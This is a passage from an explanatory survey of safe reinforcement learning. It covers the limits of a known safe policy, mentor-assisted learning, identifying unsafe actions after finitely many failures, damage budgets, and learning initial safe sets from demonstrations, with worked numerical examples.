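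Their own safe algorithm therefore requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and it must know that cost. In each episode, it follows the known policy with probability λ and a new policy otherwise. In the first episode it knows nothing about the new policy, so it uses

λ = (C − d) / (C − β),

where C is the largest possible total cost, d the cost limit and β the known policy's expected cost. For the warehouse robot, a collision costs 1, the limit is 5% and the slow route has a cost of 2%. This gives λ = 0.95/0.98, or about 96.9%, so the robot can use an untested policy with a probability of about 3.1%. Even if that policy always causes a collision, the overall probability is 0.9694 × 0.02 + 0.0306 × 1 = 5%.

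If the known policy's cost were exactly 5%, λ would be 1 and the robot could never try another policy. The robot also needs to know this cost to calculate λ. As the robot collects data, the algorithm replaces C with an upper bound on the new policy's cost, which lets it use the new policy more often.

But the limit applies only to the average, so the method is unsuitable where a single crash is unacceptable.

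Stradi and colleagues also show how much harm an algorithm can avoid under weaker assumptions. The table gives the total excess cost over T episodes, counted so that safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones. In all three cases, the regret grows roughly in proportion to √T.

| What the algorithm can rely on | Total excess cost |
|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limits | Grows roughly as √T |
| Some policy is strictly within the limits | At most a constant |
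| A known policy is strictly within the limits, by a known amount | None, with high probability |

In the second case, the algorithm first searches for a strictly safe policy and may break the limits during the search. It then uses that policy as it would a known one. The bound on the search's length is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the slack of the safest policy, so halving the slack multiplies the bound by 16. A small slack also reduces reward. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's excess cost grows more slowly than √T, its regret must be at least on the order of √T/ρ in some problems.

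### Asking a mentor

An agent that cannot tell which of two actions is safe may be able to ask someone who can. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI system. In each round, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in its round, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor should tend to zero.

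The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L.

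Their first theorem shows that this is not enough. If the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question tends to zero, the regret tends to 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Local generalization keeps the risk of each wrong action small, but these risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and L = 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

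The second theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of choices matches some policy in the class. The class in the proof has a VC dimension of 10,000, because any combination of correct actions across the sections is possible. The class of policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has a VC dimension of only 1, and a single answer from the mentor rules out many possible distances.

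A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are sufficiently random. If they can arrive in any order, including the most misleading one, the class must meet the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the braking rule does not meet this condition if distances can take any value, because every new obstacle could appear at a distance where the agent is still unsure.

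The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight (or each policy in a finite approximation, if the class is infinite). In every round it does the following:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action.
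4. If even that situation is too different from the current one, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent chooses a different action from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm when it does. For example, suppose L = 1, the agent disagrees with the mentor 50 times, and it never relies on a situation more than 0.001 away. Then it adds at most 50 × 0.001 = 5% to the risk of catastrophe. A smaller distance limit makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with the right limit for each T, both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question tend to zero as T grows.

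Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also asks for help, but does so when plausible models of the person make different predictions. Plaut and colleagues compare situations instead, because calculations with such models are often intractable.

### When an error cannot be undone

The 2025 paper extends the result to reinforcement learning with rewards. The agent never returns to its starting point, and some of its actions may be irreversible. Regret is the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus the agent's total. An agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven therefore has very large regret. Some earlier definitions count this agent as successful because it does as well as possible after entering Hell.

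The main new step in the proof connects reward to the earlier result about catastrophe. For any set of states, the proof takes how much the agent's action changes the probability that the next state is in the set, compared with the mentor's action, and treats this change as a loss of safety. Since the algorithm never uses the safety probabilities, its guarantee covers every set at once. The agent therefore visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor would, and earns nearly as much reward on average.

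Under the same kinds of assumptions as before, the average regret per round and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question both tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. But convergence is extremely slow when many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds, where n is the number of dimensions. They reach 1% after about 100 million rounds in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten. The mentor's answers have to cover the whole region the agent might visit, and that region grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

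This approach also depends on how the agent measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the mentor's answer for one spot could be dangerous for the other, so a good measure would have to treat them as very different.

The agent must be able to find the exact distance to the nearest relevant past state, but it does not need to know L or the formula behind the measure. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also show that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even for a class with a finite VC dimension, because any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal.

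### What the mentor must be like

The agent learns to be only about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it gets through 10,000 rounds safely only 37% of the time. An agent could match that rate and have no regret. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period, and suggests that it may be better to avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

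The mentor does not have to earn the highest possible reward, but the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy (2019), whose work the 2025 paper discusses, proved that an agent can eventually do better than a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. However, the proof assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

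The theory also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers before the agent has to act. A surgeon watching an operation could answer in time, but a remote driver may not be able to take over a car before it crashes. People also get tired and change their minds, which a fixed policy does not capture.

### Finding every unsafe action after finitely many failures

If no mentor is available, an agent can learn from failures it survives. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can identify every unsafe action in a finite expected number of steps.

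In the simplest case, the agent chooses among several machines, and any machine that can cause damage counts as unsafe. The agent keeps trying machines at random and discards a machine the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine, and it eventually discards every unsafe one.

Suppose there are ten machines, three of which cause damage 5% of the time. Each unsafe machine takes 20 tries on average to cause damage, so the agent tries unsafe machines about 60 times in total. It suffers exactly three failures, one per unsafe machine. By the paper's bound, it finds all three in at most 254 tries on average, including tries of safe machines.

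The remaining list always contains every safe machine, but it may also contain unsafe ones, so it starts out like an optimistic set. The agent cannot tell when it has removed the last unsafe machine. If the engineer knows that there are at most three unsafe machines and that each fails at least 5% of the time, about 1,015 tries are enough to make the list a certified set with δ = 0.05. Without a known minimum failure rate, no fixed number of tries is enough, because a machine that fails once in a billion tries can run for a very long time before it fails.

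In a Markov decision process, damage can come well after the action that made it inevitable. The method therefore marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage directly or leads to a state where every action is already marked. In the earlier braking example, the method first marks the last moment before the wall, after a crash. With further attempts, it marks earlier positions, back to the point where the car could still have stopped.

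The expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe pairs is at most

(ℓ + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1),

where ℓ is the longest delay before damage can appear, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With 100 states, four actions, a delay of five steps and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 144,000 samples. It assumes that the agent can start from any state and try any action there, as in a simulator.

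Once the agent has marked every unsafe pair, the policies that avoid those pairs make up the true safe set. Because no harm is allowed, there is no risk budget for states to share, so a list of permitted actions can describe this set exactly. But the requirement is so strict that even the warehouse robot's slow route, which has a 2% risk of a collision, would be unsafe.

### Allowing some damage

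One way to relax the requirement is to allow a fixed number of damaging events per trajectory. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, calculate the smallest budget k(s, a) that is certain to cover all future damage after action a in state s, if the agent acts as carefully as possible from then on:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

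Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. A policy is safe exactly when it never takes an action that requires more than the remaining budget. For example, a robot that may bump into things twice can keep using narrow passages until it has had two bumps, and must then take only routes where a bump is impossible. The agent must therefore keep track of the damage it has suffered. The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but the paper also shows how to learn the budgets from an approximate model.

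Another option is to tolerate a small failure rate. One failure then no longer proves that a machine is unsafe, so the agent needs a statistical test. After each try, the test in the first paper compares how likely the results are under two failure rates, the limit μ and a lower rate μ − ε. The agent discards the machine once the results are at least 1/α times as likely under μ as under μ − ε.

The test eventually discards every machine whose failure rate is above the limit μ. It discards a machine at or below the lower rate, μ − ε, with probability at most α. This bound does not apply to safe machines between the two rates. For example, if μ = 10%, ε = 5 percentage points and α = 5%, the test eventually discards any machine that fails more than about 7.2% of the time, even though a rate of 8% is within the limit.

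A smaller ε protects more safe machines but delays the detection of unsafe ones. With ε = 5 points, a machine just over the limit takes between about 145 and 180 tries on average to detect. With ε = 1 point, it takes more than 5,000. (The paper's bound of 146 tries for the first case doesn't account for how far the evidence can jump past the threshold on the last try.) A smaller α has a similar effect. In a simulation with 1,000 machines, about half of them unsafe, Castellano and colleagues found that with larger values of ε and α, the agent tried unsafe machines fewer times but discarded more safe ones.

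### Where failures are affordable

A finite number of failures can still be very large. Castellano and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot that had to cross a square room without hitting the walls or a central obstacle. They first trained the robot for two million episodes to find the unsafe actions, then trained it to reach a goal using only the remaining actions. After 20,000 episodes of training for the goal, this robot succeeded in all 100 test runs, while one trained with ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 49. The comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes, but it shows that ruling out unsafe actions in advance can make later tasks easier to learn.

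A team can run two million episodes in a simulator, where a crash only wastes computing time. But the resulting list describes the simulator, so the team still needs a bound on how far the real machine differs from it, or a safe way to test the real machine. On cheap hardware, such as a toy car or a small drone flying inside a net, a team might accept dozens of real failures, but even one is unacceptable when it could kill a patient or black out a city.

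*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that an agent needs less information if it only has to correct one existing controller. Suppose the controller proposes an action of 0.5, only actions from 0 to 0.3 are safe, and the agent corrects the controller by picking the nearest permitted action. The nearest safe action is 0.3, so the agent has to learn that the actions between 0.3 and 0.7 are unsafe, because they are at least as close to 0.5. It never needs to know about actions above 0.7, because they are farther from 0.5 than 0.3 is.

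In a toy problem with a hovering vehicle, which had one state variable and one action variable, their method learned a safe controller for nearly all the states where safety was possible. Learning took 196 samples over 20 episodes, with four failures. The final controller's actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average, although the learned set left out 43% of the safe state-action pairs. A set learned this way may also contain unsafe pairs that this controller would never choose, so it is not certified and another controller could not rely on it.

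The 2025 mentor paper suggests learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person might become more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Its theory does not yet cover such learning.

### How much data an initial safe set needs

A team can also collect examples of success and failure beforehand and use them to learn an initial safe set. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, tested how the amount and variety of these data affect later learning. Their demonstrations included runs that reached the goal and deliberate violations of the constraints. They trained neural networks on these demonstrations to learn which states were in the safe set, how the agent moved and where the constraints were. The agent then used the networks to plan its actions and kept updating them as it gathered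 more data.

The three test tasks used camera images. In the first, the agent steered around a block by controlling its velocity. In the second, it moved through a narrow passage between two chambers. In the third, it steered around a block by controlling its acceleration, and the images did not show its speed. With fewer than 125 demonstrations on the first task or 50 on the second, the agent earned no reward. It did not learn the third task reliably with any number of demonstrations tested.

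The failures occurred because agents trained on too few demonstrations often missed the goal, and updating the networks on these attempts shrank the safe set. In one example on the first task, the set was practically empty after 50 updates, so the agent treated every move as unsafe and stayed at the start.

Quessy and colleagues' remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the last 25 episodes from the training data if their return was too low. With this change, the agent learned the first task from 25 demonstrations and the third from 125. The method keeps the safe set from collapsing, but some of the episodes it deletes may have shown real dangers, and the comparison measured reward, not collisions.

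To study variety, they used three datasets for the first task, each with 100 demonstrations that reached the goal and 100 that broke the constraints. The first dataset came from hand-written controllers. The second came from an agent that had taught itself several behaviours in simulation. The third combined hand-written constraint violations with learned ways of reaching the goal.

The agent trained on the hand-written demonstrations learned the task fastest, but after 50 episodes of further training, the agent trained on the fully self-taught data had a larger safe set and a better picture of its surroundings. Quessy and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both good examples of the task and a variety of other behaviour, including failures. The self-taught data took four million steps of simulated training to produce, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for breaking the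 constraint. The engineer therefore still had to define the constraint and provide a simulator in which the agent could break it.
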